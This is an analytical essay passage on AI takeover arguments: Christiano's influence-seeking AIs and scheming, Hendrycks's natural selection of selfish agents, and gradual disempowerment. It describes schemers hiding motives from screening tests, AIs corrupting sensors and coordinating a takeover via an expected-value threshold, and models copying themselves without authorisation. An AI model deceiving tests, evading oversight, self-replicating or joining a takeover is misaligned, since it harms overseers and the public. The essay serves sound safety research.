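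These motives can all earn top scores, so we cannot predict from the scores which one training will produce. The essay therefore considers factors other than selection. There are more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to spend time reasoning about why it should behave well, and training may favour faster systems. Current models also often finish training without ever trying cheats that would have raised their scores, so selection cannot favour those cheats.

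How dangerous the outcome is depends partly on the AI's motives. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described an AI that runs warehouse logistics and cares only about the delivery figures that flow back into its training. It has a reason to tamper with the figures, and eventually to make sure that nobody can correct them. He called the other possibility, a system that behaves well to pursue some arbitrary goal of its own, "radically more speculative". Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) described the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and judged fitness-seekers notably safer in many ways than classic schemers. This supports the claim that training can favour motives nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence for the patient, concealed influence-seekers that Part II needs.

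### Can developers screen them out?

Christiano argues for premise 5 on the grounds that any test rewards whatever passes it. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. He calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and says they work only while the suppressor understands more than its target. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the immune systems must be automated too, and they then face the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

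The 2025 essay describes a test that could catch some reward-seeking systems. Developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that only wants reward accepts and so reveals its motive, whereas one that wants to stay in use declines. This screening removes crude reward-seekers but leaves the more careful influence-seekers. It could still catch some of those, because a schemer may mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and developers may learn to read a model's internal computations, which it may be unable to disguise.

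A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in use, depending on the motives behind it. It also concedes that the model omits an important possibility, that an AI system's motives may change when it reflects on them. Selection in training would then set only the system's initial motives, and a system that had passed every test could still become an influence-seeker, or stop being one.

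### Competition as a safeguard

Christiano writes that influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a complex system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Here competition might protect human control, because other systems could hold back one that tries to expand.

In the comments under the post, one reader argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make disasters less likely. The reader noted that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make such a day likely. Another reader replied that once influence-seekers are strong enough, a catastrophe may be a quicker or surer route to power than working within the rules, especially if they expect people to organise and take their influence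 back. They also don't need a firm agreement with one another, since many commanders seized power at around the same time without one during China's warlord era. The first reader answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. Coordinating against other systems looks difficult if each has about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each has as much as a country.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepted much of the objection, agreeing that if one AI system behaves badly, others will oppose it or alert people. But he thinks there are two stable situations. In one, every system expects the others to side with people, so none rebels. In the other, every system expects the others to rebel, so rebelling is safe.

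Suppose a system values its current standing at 2, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed attempt at −5. It joins a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above about 47 per cent (10p − 5(1 − p) > 2, so p > 7/15). If a war raises its estimate from 30 to 50 per cent, it changes sides, and so does every system with similar values and beliefs. Policing therefore works best when AI systems differ. If they all come from similar training, they may compete for customers every day and still join the same takeover. The mechanism at this stage is that each system acts on what it expects the others to do.

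Christiano also warned in the talk that punishing small rebellions could teach systems to attempt only large ones. He described his conclusions as speculative, with probabilities in the "tens of percent". If the problem is real, he expected researchers to see clear experimental signs first.

### Actors who decline to automate

Christiano's second story, published in 2021, develops the remark about states that slow down into a fuller mechanism. In this story, AI systems run factories, investment and defence, and their makers train them to produce results that look good to people. People respond to early frauds with better sensors and audits, but eventually the machines corrupt the sensors themselves, and people end up dead or powerless.

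In this story people still understand enough to shut everything down, and many are frightened. But no country can stop alone without accepting "military irrelevance", and its AI systems give good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped while China did not. Governments adopt new safety rules as long as the rules do not make them less competitive. Cities have even less choice, because once drones with untraceable owners can steal, kidnap and extort, every city needs automated defences. Most individuals stay well away from the automated economy, but this does not save them.

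Declining to automate now has disadvantages that the 2019 post left out, above all exposure to attack. But no state in the story declines and then loses. Governments keep automating because they believe the forecasts, so they are again acting on anticipation. Christiano also assumes the pressure by making AI work well enough to be "obligatory if you want to remain competitive", and he and the AI researcher Andrew Critch have disagreed about the size of that advantage. He considered the story unusually pessimistic about the technical problem and unusually optimistic about how competently society would respond. He set it in a world that changes within about three years, and thought it would be much less frightening if the change were slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

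If fear of rivals keeps governments from stopping, an agreement to stop together could remove that reason to continue. A commenter asked whether AI negotiators might arrange an international halt. Christiano replied that he did not think this was infeasible, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure he had described.

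## Reconstructing Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Christiano's influence-seekers arise while developers train a system. Hendrycks looks mainly at what happens afterwards, when companies, governments and private users choose among many AI agents, copy the ones that work for them and drop the rest.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build agents that care about people, but he expects less caring agents from other developers to outcompete them.

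Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. In the appendix, he counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, or if it helps engineers build successors that are harder to interpret. An agent can therefore be selfish while doing exactly what its owner asked, so even a proof that selfish agents spread would not show that their owners lose control.

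### How AI agents meet the Lewontin conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. Hendrycks calls these variation, retention and differential fitness.

Hendrycks expects variation because users will adapt general models to different purposes, as an army and an advertising firm would, and because a group of different models tends to be more accurate than any single one. Retention requires only that each version somewhat resemble the last. Developers can copy or modify an agent, agents can imitate one another, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.

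As for fitness, agents that serve their users well will spread, but so will agents that only seem to. Hendrycks also argues that a company will probably discard an agent that is easy to switch off and keep one that its daily operations depend on.

Evolution could also be fast, because its speed depends on the number of generations. A human generation takes decades, while AI systems that modify themselves might go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. Hendrycks therefore writes that "evolution by natural selection is assured given basic conditions" and treats only its intensity as uncertain. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, differ greatly from one another, or face strong economic or international competition.

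### Agents are one population and companies another

Hendrycks switches between two populations without saying so. One is AI agents, which people copy and adapt. The other is companies and countries, and he writes that those that resist handing decisions to AI "will simply be outcompeted".

| | AI agents | Companies and countries |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Goals, abilities and constraints | How much they leave to AI |
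| What preserves a trait | Copying, adaptation, imitation | Routines and rules |
| What counts as success | More copies in use | Growth or survival |
| What spreads, if the argument is right | Selfish agents | Organisations with less human control |

Either population can change while the other stays the same. If every lender in a country replaces its AI agent with a more deceptive one, the agents have changed completely even though no lender has closed. Lenders that keep their loan officers could also fail one after another while every lender uses the same AI model.

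Selection among agents can even oppose selection among companies. Suppose an agent becomes so hard to remove that a company keeps it for three years after a better one comes on the market. The agent does well but the company does badly, so competition between companies works against such agents. An agent that deceives customers for the company may raise its profits, and competition between companies then favours that agent. Both agents are selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but only the one that resists removal takes control away from the company's managers.

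Hendrycks's argument about companies relies largely on an analogy. A clothing company that insisted on manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms, and he expects the same of businesses that keep using human labour where AI does the work better. But the owners of industrial looms still decided what the looms made and when they stopped. The analogy supports the claim that companies will have to use AI, but not that they will have to give up the power to correct or stop it. Keeping that power may cost them much less than doing the work by hand.

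Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI weapons if they use them, and certain defeat if they hold back while their opponents do not. Such leaders might rationally take the risk. But they would be acting because they anticipate defeat, and the example works even if no cautious state has disappeared.

### What the conditions leave open

Many harmless things meet the Lewontin conditions. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives ten examples, including languages, musical genres and car designs, and notes that regulation can influence which car designs succeed. A population that meets the conditions may therefore become more dangerous or safer, depending on what succeeds in it.

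The appendix takes a more exact version of the conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. His *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) examines cases in which individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents and some individuals reproduce more than others, yet the population does not change. One case, which he credits to Robert Brandon, concerns wealth. Richer people have more children, and those children tend to be richer than other children. But children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and the two effects cancel out.

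Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose half of all agents have loose constraints, and users make 10 per cent more copies of them than of strict agents. Copying alone would raise the share of loose agents from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one round. If developers retrain one in 22 loose agents to be strict before the next round, the share returns to exactly 50 per cent. If they always retrain more than one in eleven, loose agents decline however common they were at the start. Hendrycks could reply that developers in a race will not bother, or that they cannot retrain agents whose faults they do not notice. The Lewontin conditions do not settle these claims about developers.

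Godfrey-Smith also considers populations in which individuals of medium height reproduce most. Height varies and children inherit it, but the average stays the same because tall and short individuals both do worse. Users may likewise abandon both an agent that asks permission for every step and one that empties a bank account by mistake. Selection would then keep agents at a moderate degree of independence.

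We also can't tell from the conditions how strong selection is. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as their formal basis, and we could use it to measure the strength of selection if we had growth rates, but he gives none for agents with loose or strict constraints.

### Do looser constraints win?

The step from fitness to selfishness depends on what Hendrycks calls side-constraints, instructions such as "don't lie" that limit how an agent may reach its goal. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that need only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should do at least as well.

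Whether the looser agent does better than the strict one depends on the cost of its extra options. Suppose each agent has ten chances a month to gain $2,000 by breaking a rule, and each detected offence costs $50,000. If 2 per cent of offences are detected, each offence earns $1,000 on average (2,000 − 0.02 × 50,000), and the looser agent earns $10,000 a month more than the strict one. If 5 per cent are detected, each offence loses $500 on average. A looser agent that knows this will obey the rule and earn the same as the strict one. If it still believes the risk is 2 per cent, it will break the rule and lose its owner $5,000 a month.

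The comparison also assumes that everyone treats the two agents alike. If a bank can verify that an agent never lies, it may offer that agent better terms than one that keeps the option of lying. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity and reputation can sustain cooperation, but he expects them to protect people only as long as people have something to offer AI. People still have something to offer while companies sell to them.

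Even if the agent with looser constraints wins, its owner may remain in control. Managers who tell an agent not to get caught have set its goal, and they may be able to read its records and stop it. The public loses protection in this case, but the managers still control the agent. To conclude that the company itself loses control, Hendrycks must show that agents work against the people who use them.

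Hendrycks argues that such agents would survive because they behave well whenever someone might punish them. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, he says, since many aggressive people restrain themselves when they are likely to be caught. He also cites Volkswagen, which installed software that cut its cars' emissions during tests. But Volkswagen chose to install the software, so this is an example of a company deceiving a regulator, not of a product escaping its maker's control.

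The appendix also weakens the prediction about which traits will spread. Hendrycks lists self-preservation and the pursuit of power in the main text among the traits that raise an agent's fitness, but explains in the appendix that both can lower it. An agent may spread its information better by giving resources to other agents like itself, or by sacrificing itself for them. Natural selection could then produce agents that readily accept being switched off, as long as copies of them continue elsewhere.

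### How much variety is there?

Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation, so a fairly uniform population adapts slowly no matter how strong the competition is.

Many AI agents are the same few models with different instructions, so they vary less than you would expect from their number. When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it altered how the tool worked for users in many organisations at once. Users can still change such settings, but a tendency to flatter people or hide mistakes may come from a model's training. Agents built on the same model will then tend to share that tendency, whatever their instructions.

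This difference greatly affects how fast selection works. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have a trait that makes them spread 10 per cent faster in each generation. If the trait lies in the instructions and users revise those every day, most agents will have it after 49 days (0.01/0.99 × 1.1^49 ≈ 1.08). If it lies in the model and developers release new models twice a year, only about 6 per cent of agents will have it after ten years, or twenty generations. Hendrycks's millions of generations would require AI systems that rewrite themselves with little human involvement.

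When there are few models, chance events also matter more. One popular release or one bankruptcy can change the whole population for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If the most popular model has a dangerous trait, that trait is widespread, although selection never favoured it.

### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe. His evidence is the shift from symbolic AI, which follows rules that people write, to deep learning, in which a network learns from examples or practice. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched more than 200 million moves a second using rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a deep-learning program of the 2010s, was given only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. After two hours it was beating typical human players, and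 unlike Deep Blue it could also master Go. But people could not find the reasons for its moves by reading its code.

Researchers gave up transparency when they adopted deep learning. But Hendrycks does not show that laboratories that stayed with symbolic AI shrank while the others grew. A laboratory with no rivals would also have switched if it wanted a program that could play Go. Researchers could copy the more successful method, so no organisation had to fail for it to spread.

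Opacity may also have spread only because it came with ability, as a lack of loan officers might spread because it came with better data. Engineers wanted programs that played well, and these happened to be opaque. If this is right, competition would not stop an equally capable method that was easier to inspect from replacing deep learning. AlphaZero's users also kept most of the control that people had over Deep Blue, since they set AlphaZero's objective and could stop it, but they lost the ability to understand the program's decisions.

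In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point to technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines publish their safety records and try to persuade passengers that they take safety seriously. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed failures in the airline's security, costly settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had expected economic pressure to weaken its standards.

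Hendrycks also uses aviation, but to argue for regulation. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years under a regulator that must approve new aircraft. Both accounts are plausible, and we can't tell from this case what airlines would have done without the regulator. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI may be harder to make safe. Engineers know how a reactor can fail, for instance through loss of coolant. AI has many more uses, and its builders understand it less well.

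### Who does the selecting?

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks's paper by asking for a model. Biology and economics have many models of evolution and competition, and Cowen did not see why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had not built one. He suggested two assumptions that the model should include.

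Cowen argued that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since they do not generally look for ruthless employees. Hendrycks's list of successful traits begins with usefulness, so the two partly agree. They differ over how often an agent can succeed by merely seeming useful. This probably depends on the task. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but a client may need twenty years to find out whether pension advice was good.

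The other assumption was that people can use contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can pay an agent so that it works in the principal's interest. Cowen wrote that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, people may get the best possible result from them. If the systems dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work, and if they shirk completely, people may stop investing in them. Contracts work only if an AI system values what people can pay and cannot take it without working. Cowen limited the claim to an early period.

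*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models part of the problem by examining how AI agents adapt to a permanent change in their environment. It separates selection among existing variants, learned improvements that later models inherit, and search effort that agents direct themselves. The distinction between selection and inherited improvement resembles the one between selection and switching among firms. A model of the kind Cowen wanted would also include the people who decide which agents to keep.

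Boudry and Friederich argue in *Philosophical Studies* that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI will evolve, but then expects the results that blind selection produces in the wild. Animal breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many dogs meek and obedient, partly because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

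Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

In his appendix, Hendrycks considered the objection from artificial selection. He replied that breeders cannot remove traits that agents conceal and may depend on some agents too much to replace them. His main argument was that competition limits what breeders can choose. A developer who selects for unselfish agents will lose to one who does not, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. But Godfrey-Smith was explaining why a definition of natural selection need not exclude breeding. Selection produced both wolves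 and spaniels, but predicting their behaviour still requires knowing whether people did the selecting.

The appendix is right that breeders are not free to choose whatever they like, since a developer whose products nobody buys cannot influence the population for long. But what competition rewards depends on the buyers. If they want agents they can understand and stop, developers will compete to supply them. Hendrycks's argument requires buyers who prefer agents that are harder to control, or who cannot tell the difference, and his evidence does not settle whether such buyers will outnumber the others.

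Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that understood how people were selecting it would hide its motives. They object that this explanation presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce. To count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Flawed training could supply the initial selfishness, as the essay on behavioural selection suggests, and selection by users might then preserve it. But Hendrycks's argument would then depend on Christiano's and would not be a separate reason to expect selfish AI.

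### AI that copies itself

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Natural selection could then favour systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that later copies inherit. Most computer viruses copy themselves and spread at different rates, but they have no source of new variation. Boudry and Friederich also think that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. People would have lost control in that case too, but not because of natural selection.

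In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry noted that this distinction is close to the one he and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral AI, but he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than the paper suggests.

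Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite Hendrycks in arguing that even breeding can go wrong. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails in 3 of every 10,000 uses has about a one in twenty chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without an error, yet it would fail about 300 times in a million uses. This shows how a dangerous agent could pass inspection, but not that dangerous agents would spread faster than safe ones.

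Müller and colleagues support the ecosystem scenario with experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution. The experiments are evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, which a feral population would need to do. They do not show that the copies would develop inherited differences or find enough computing power to compete for long. AI systems that could alter their own copies might introduce such differences deliberately.

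Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but point out that regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose that existing risk management should also assess evolvability, in both the model and the system around it. Possible measures include how many copies start without a person's approval and how often changes pass from one copy to the next. These measures would also help settle the disagreement between Boudry and his critics over how close AI is to the feral case.

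### Stopping the process

Hendrycks thinks the outcome is avoidable. He writes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection, and he urges companies and states to cooperate. He cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

Limiting competition among AI agents would take a different agreement from limiting it among companies. As long as most agents come from a few model families, a small number of developers could agree on which traits to exclude. An agreement to keep people in charge would have to cover every company or state that could gain by breaking it. Models that anyone can download and modify make the agreement among developers harder to enforce, and AI systems that copy themselves would not be party to either agreement.

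## Reconstructing the gradual disempowerment argument

Hendrycks's argument needs AI agents with selfish traits, but the argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not. They allow that every AI system may follow its operator's instructions, and they assume no coordinated attempt to seize power. They argue that people could still permanently lose their influence because the economy, the state and culture would no longer need them. A second version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

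### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems openly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
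4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them fail together, people end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to secure even their own survival.

The implicit influence in claim 2 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government funded by income tax loses money when its workers fall ill or emigrate, so it has a reason to look after them even if none of them can vote. Critics of claim 5 include Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual disempowerment paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse.

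None of the six claims mentions competition. The third begins with "if", and none of the others explains why institutions would come to rely less on people. According to the paper's summary, AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, so decision-makers will come under pressure to involve fewer of them. The summary then adds: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The abstracts of both versions of the paper leave out this selection claim.

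### Who displaces whom

The claim means something different depending on whether the decision-maker is a person or an organisation. Suppose a lender's head of credit insists on human sign-off, and the board replaces her with someone who abolishes it. This is selection among managers, because one who resisted has lost her place to one who did not. But the lender is still in business, so among lenders it is switching. The board may have acted only because sign-off was losing money, so the claim could be true of managers everywhere even if no firm closed.

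Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim about firms. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. They offer no model of this and no estimate of what oversight costs. Without those, nobody can calculate how much faster the companies that hand over control would grow, or how many years the others would take to become uncompetitive.

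The word "strict" also matters, because competition could remove strict oversight and keep a narrower form of human control. The lender in the earlier example has officers review 1,000 applications a day at $10 each, and they catch five bad loans that would have cost $1,500 apiece. Reviewing everything loses $2,500 a day. If software can pick out the 50 riskiest applications, and these include four of the five bad loans, reviewing only those costs $500 and saves $6,000. The lender then earns $5,500 a day more than a rival that reviews nothing. To predict that competition removes human control altogether, one would have to show that the narrower forms lose money too.

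Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, returned to competition in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), written with others. They argue that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, but their work departs from those people's values, economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values. In this version, the loss of human values spreads because it accompanies efficiency, and it would stop spreading if other teams could be just as efficient without it.

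Kulveit and colleagues also expect geopolitical competition to push states towards AI. As in Christiano's second story, governments could give in to that pressure out of fear alone, before any cautious state had lost. We need historical evidence to judge whether cautious states do lose.

In culture, the competitors are variants, such as songs, slogans, beliefs and customs, which spread when somebody copies them. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that groups with a sufficiently harmful culture used to die out or adopt a better one. His extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. He thinks this pressure has weakened because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture. AI systems could now create and pass on culture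 largely among themselves.

So the cultural argument contains two opposite worries about selection. Selection between human groups has become too weak to remove harmful customs, while a new selection among cultural variants may favour those that spread well through machines. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such variants to a virus that is adapted to one species and occasionally infects another. Nothing limits the harm the virus does to the second species, because it does not depend on that species to survive. Neither worry is quite the claim about resisters, because a listener can ignore AI music without losing anything, even if a musician who refuses to use AI may lose her audience.

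### The other pressures

Kulveit and colleagues list several further reasons why organisations will involve fewer people. Most of them would operate without any rival.

| Pressure | What happens | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Firms can copy an AI system quickly, whereas people need years of training. | Incentive |
| Governance gaps | Firms adopt AI faster than governments can regulate it. | Incentive |
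| Anticipatory disinvestment | Firms and individuals stop paying for skills they expect AI to replace. | Anticipation |
| Administrative efficiency | Governments use AI to run services better or more cheaply. | Incentive |

Scalability could also lead to selection, since a firm that can double its workforce of AI agents in a week may outgrow one that has to train people. But the scalability argument is mainly about labour. A firm can run 10,000 copies of an agent while one manager keeps the power to stop them all. Her control becomes harder to exercise as the copies multiply, because she can no longer review what each one does.

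Governance gaps also create the variation that selection acts on, because some firms will probably operate without human control if no rule requires it.

Anticipatory disinvestment differs slightly from the case of the lender who drops sign-off for fear of a faster rival, because it starts from a belief about technology. That belief can still bring about what it predicts. Suppose young people expect AI to take over lending, so they stop training as loan officers. Officers become scarce, and the cost of a review rises from $10 to $16. The lender whose officers prevent $15,000 of losses a day now pays $16,000 a day for their reviews, so sign-off costs more than it saves, even though the AI has not improved.

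Duvenaud gives a similar example in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says competitive pressure would force people to delegate even if everyone preferred to keep humans in charge, because letting a human surgeon operate would look irresponsible once machines were better. But a hospital with no competitors would have the same reason to use the better surgeon. The example is persuasive because it shows an incentive that even well-meaning people would follow, but it doesn't support the claim that hospitals with human surgeons will close.

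### Why institutions serve people

The paper's central thesis is about dependence. Kulveit (2025) gave what he called its shortest useful summary in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a defence published days after the paper. In his summary, civilisation serves human interests mostly because people are extremely useful to the economy, to states and to the evolution of culture. When human thought stops being useful, these systems should be expected to serve people less well. The summary does not include a claim that anyone loses to a rival.

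The gradual disempowerment argument does not need competition. Suppose there is only one country, and its ruler cares about nothing but revenue. Schools cost $10 billion a year and raise later tax receipts by $12 billion, because educated people earn more, so the ruler funds them. Then AI takes over most work, and the same schools add only $4 billion to receipts. The ruler now gains by closing them.

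*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the situation to that of oil states, which live on oil income and so need their citizens' work less. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose citizens have little say in government. Their example suggests that a ruler who does not need people's work may still provide for them while denying them influence.

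In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the thesis but puts less weight on taxes. He thinks rulers restrain themselves mainly because people can rebel or refuse to work, and both threats weaken once machines do the fighting and the work.

Past selection may explain how institutions came to serve people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, suggested that liberal democracy spread because it made countries richer and stronger, and Duvenaud agreed. Suppose a country that educates its people and lets them vote grows by 3 per cent a year, while an otherwise similar autocracy grows by 2 per cent. If they start at the same size, the democracy will be about twice as large after 70 years ((1.03/1.02)^70 ≈ 1.98). If AI then removes the advantage and both grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stop changing, and the democracy's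 rulers can abolish elections without slowing growth.

In that example, selection stops protecting people but does not start to work against them. Democracies would fall behind only if letting people take part slowed growth. Duvenaud thinks it probably will. He argues that citizens without jobs would have time and a strong reason to campaign for larger payments, and that governments that did not sideline them would face constant pressure. He does not estimate how much this would slow growth. Citizens who can vote might also catch errors that a government's AI systems miss.

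Dependence on people cannot be the whole reason institutions serve them. A commenter under Kulveit's essay asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that those who do contribute care about relatives and friends who do not. If that is right, people whose work is needed have been protecting everyone else, and could keep doing so while enough of them remain. The thesis then implies little change while AI replaces the first half of workers, and much more when it replaces the last tenth. But if rulers, owners and officials also care about other people, some protection could outlast human labour. Kulveit writes that usefulness accounts for "most" of the reason institutions serve people, but neither he nor his critics have measured how much.

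### Cowen's objection

Cowen, who had asked Hendrycks for a model, responded to the gradual disempowerment paper in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution. He called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced, and asked when humans were ever in control.

Cowen's question is a good one if "control" means that humanity as a whole steers history. Duvenaud largely concedes the point. He told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways, and that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. The thesis survives, since people can lose this good treatment even if they never controlled it. But the concession makes the argument's starting point less secure. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise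 argues that the thesis depends on how well institutions serve people now. If they serve people badly, people have less to lose, and replacing some of those institutions might be an improvement.

Loan officers who can reject an application clearly have control over that decision, and they lose it when the lender abolishes their role. Cowen's challenge applies to the step from this loss of control within a firm to the disempowerment of humanity.

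He also argued that any one person has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, with or without AI. This rarely leads to exploitation because the others do not collude. He expected AI systems to be similarly divided, with those in China and America unlikely to cooperate much. He pointed out that people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He therefore expected ownership to be widely spread, and thought lasting checks and balances were the more likely outcome.

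Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't depend on collusion. He is right, because people in the scenario lose influence through many separate decisions. Cowen's example also has another explanation, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A worker is safe from a bad employer partly because another employer would hire her. Once her work is worth nothing, competition among employers no longer protects her, even if they don't collude.

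Her savings might still protect her. If she owns shares in AI companies and the law continues to enforce property rights, she can live on the income without being useful to anybody. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would permanently lose even a small share of the economy's income. He compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison gives a reason to expect owners of old assets to fall behind, but it is weaker evidence that they would lose what they have. A person who owned a small part of a vastly richer economy might still be comfortable.

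### Where the protection might come from

Defending the argument, Kulveit describes how objectors answer a concern about one system by pointing to another. When he argues that automation will weaken people's economic power, they say that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that states will need people less, they point to culture and democratic institutions. When he says that culture may drift too, they return to the economy or government. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but complains that they all ignore a common cause, which is that each of these systems would rely less on people.

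This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on a protection that comes from people's usefulness. If voters matter to a government only because it needs their taxes and labour, elections cannot protect workers whom nobody needs. The reply is weaker against protections with another source, such as an army that obeys the constitution out of conviction, or officials who care about pensioners. An objector can also accept the common cause and argue that one of the systems will change much more slowly than the others.

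Some researchers expect AI that is loyal to its users to solve the problem. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, because such systems could warn people and help them vote and negotiate. But people can foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War, and governments may not let citizens have AI that would help them organise against the state. Kulveit adds that powerful companies and governments will probably make the most capable systems, so those systems may not be loyal to private individuals.

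### The argument without the selection claim

The six claims stay the same without the sentence about resisters, and the incentives in the table can still make institutions rely less on people. Companies would replace workers because AI is cheaper, governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies, and rulers would have less reason to invest in their citizens. This argument requires that AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, and that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, but it doesn't have to meet the conditions for selection.

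The shorter argument no longer shows that owners lose control. A lender can dismiss its whole staff while its shareholders still choose its goals and can switch its systems off. The likely result is that most people lose influence and a few gain it, but the paper predicts that humans as a whole lose influence, as Cowen rightly noticed. Mowshowitz saw the gap and proposed a seventh assumption, which he thought the paper did not state explicitly. Under this assumption, owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because this is more efficient, and those who refuse will lose to those who agree. This extends the paper's remark about strict oversight to every individual, company and government, and it needs the same missing estimate of what control costs.

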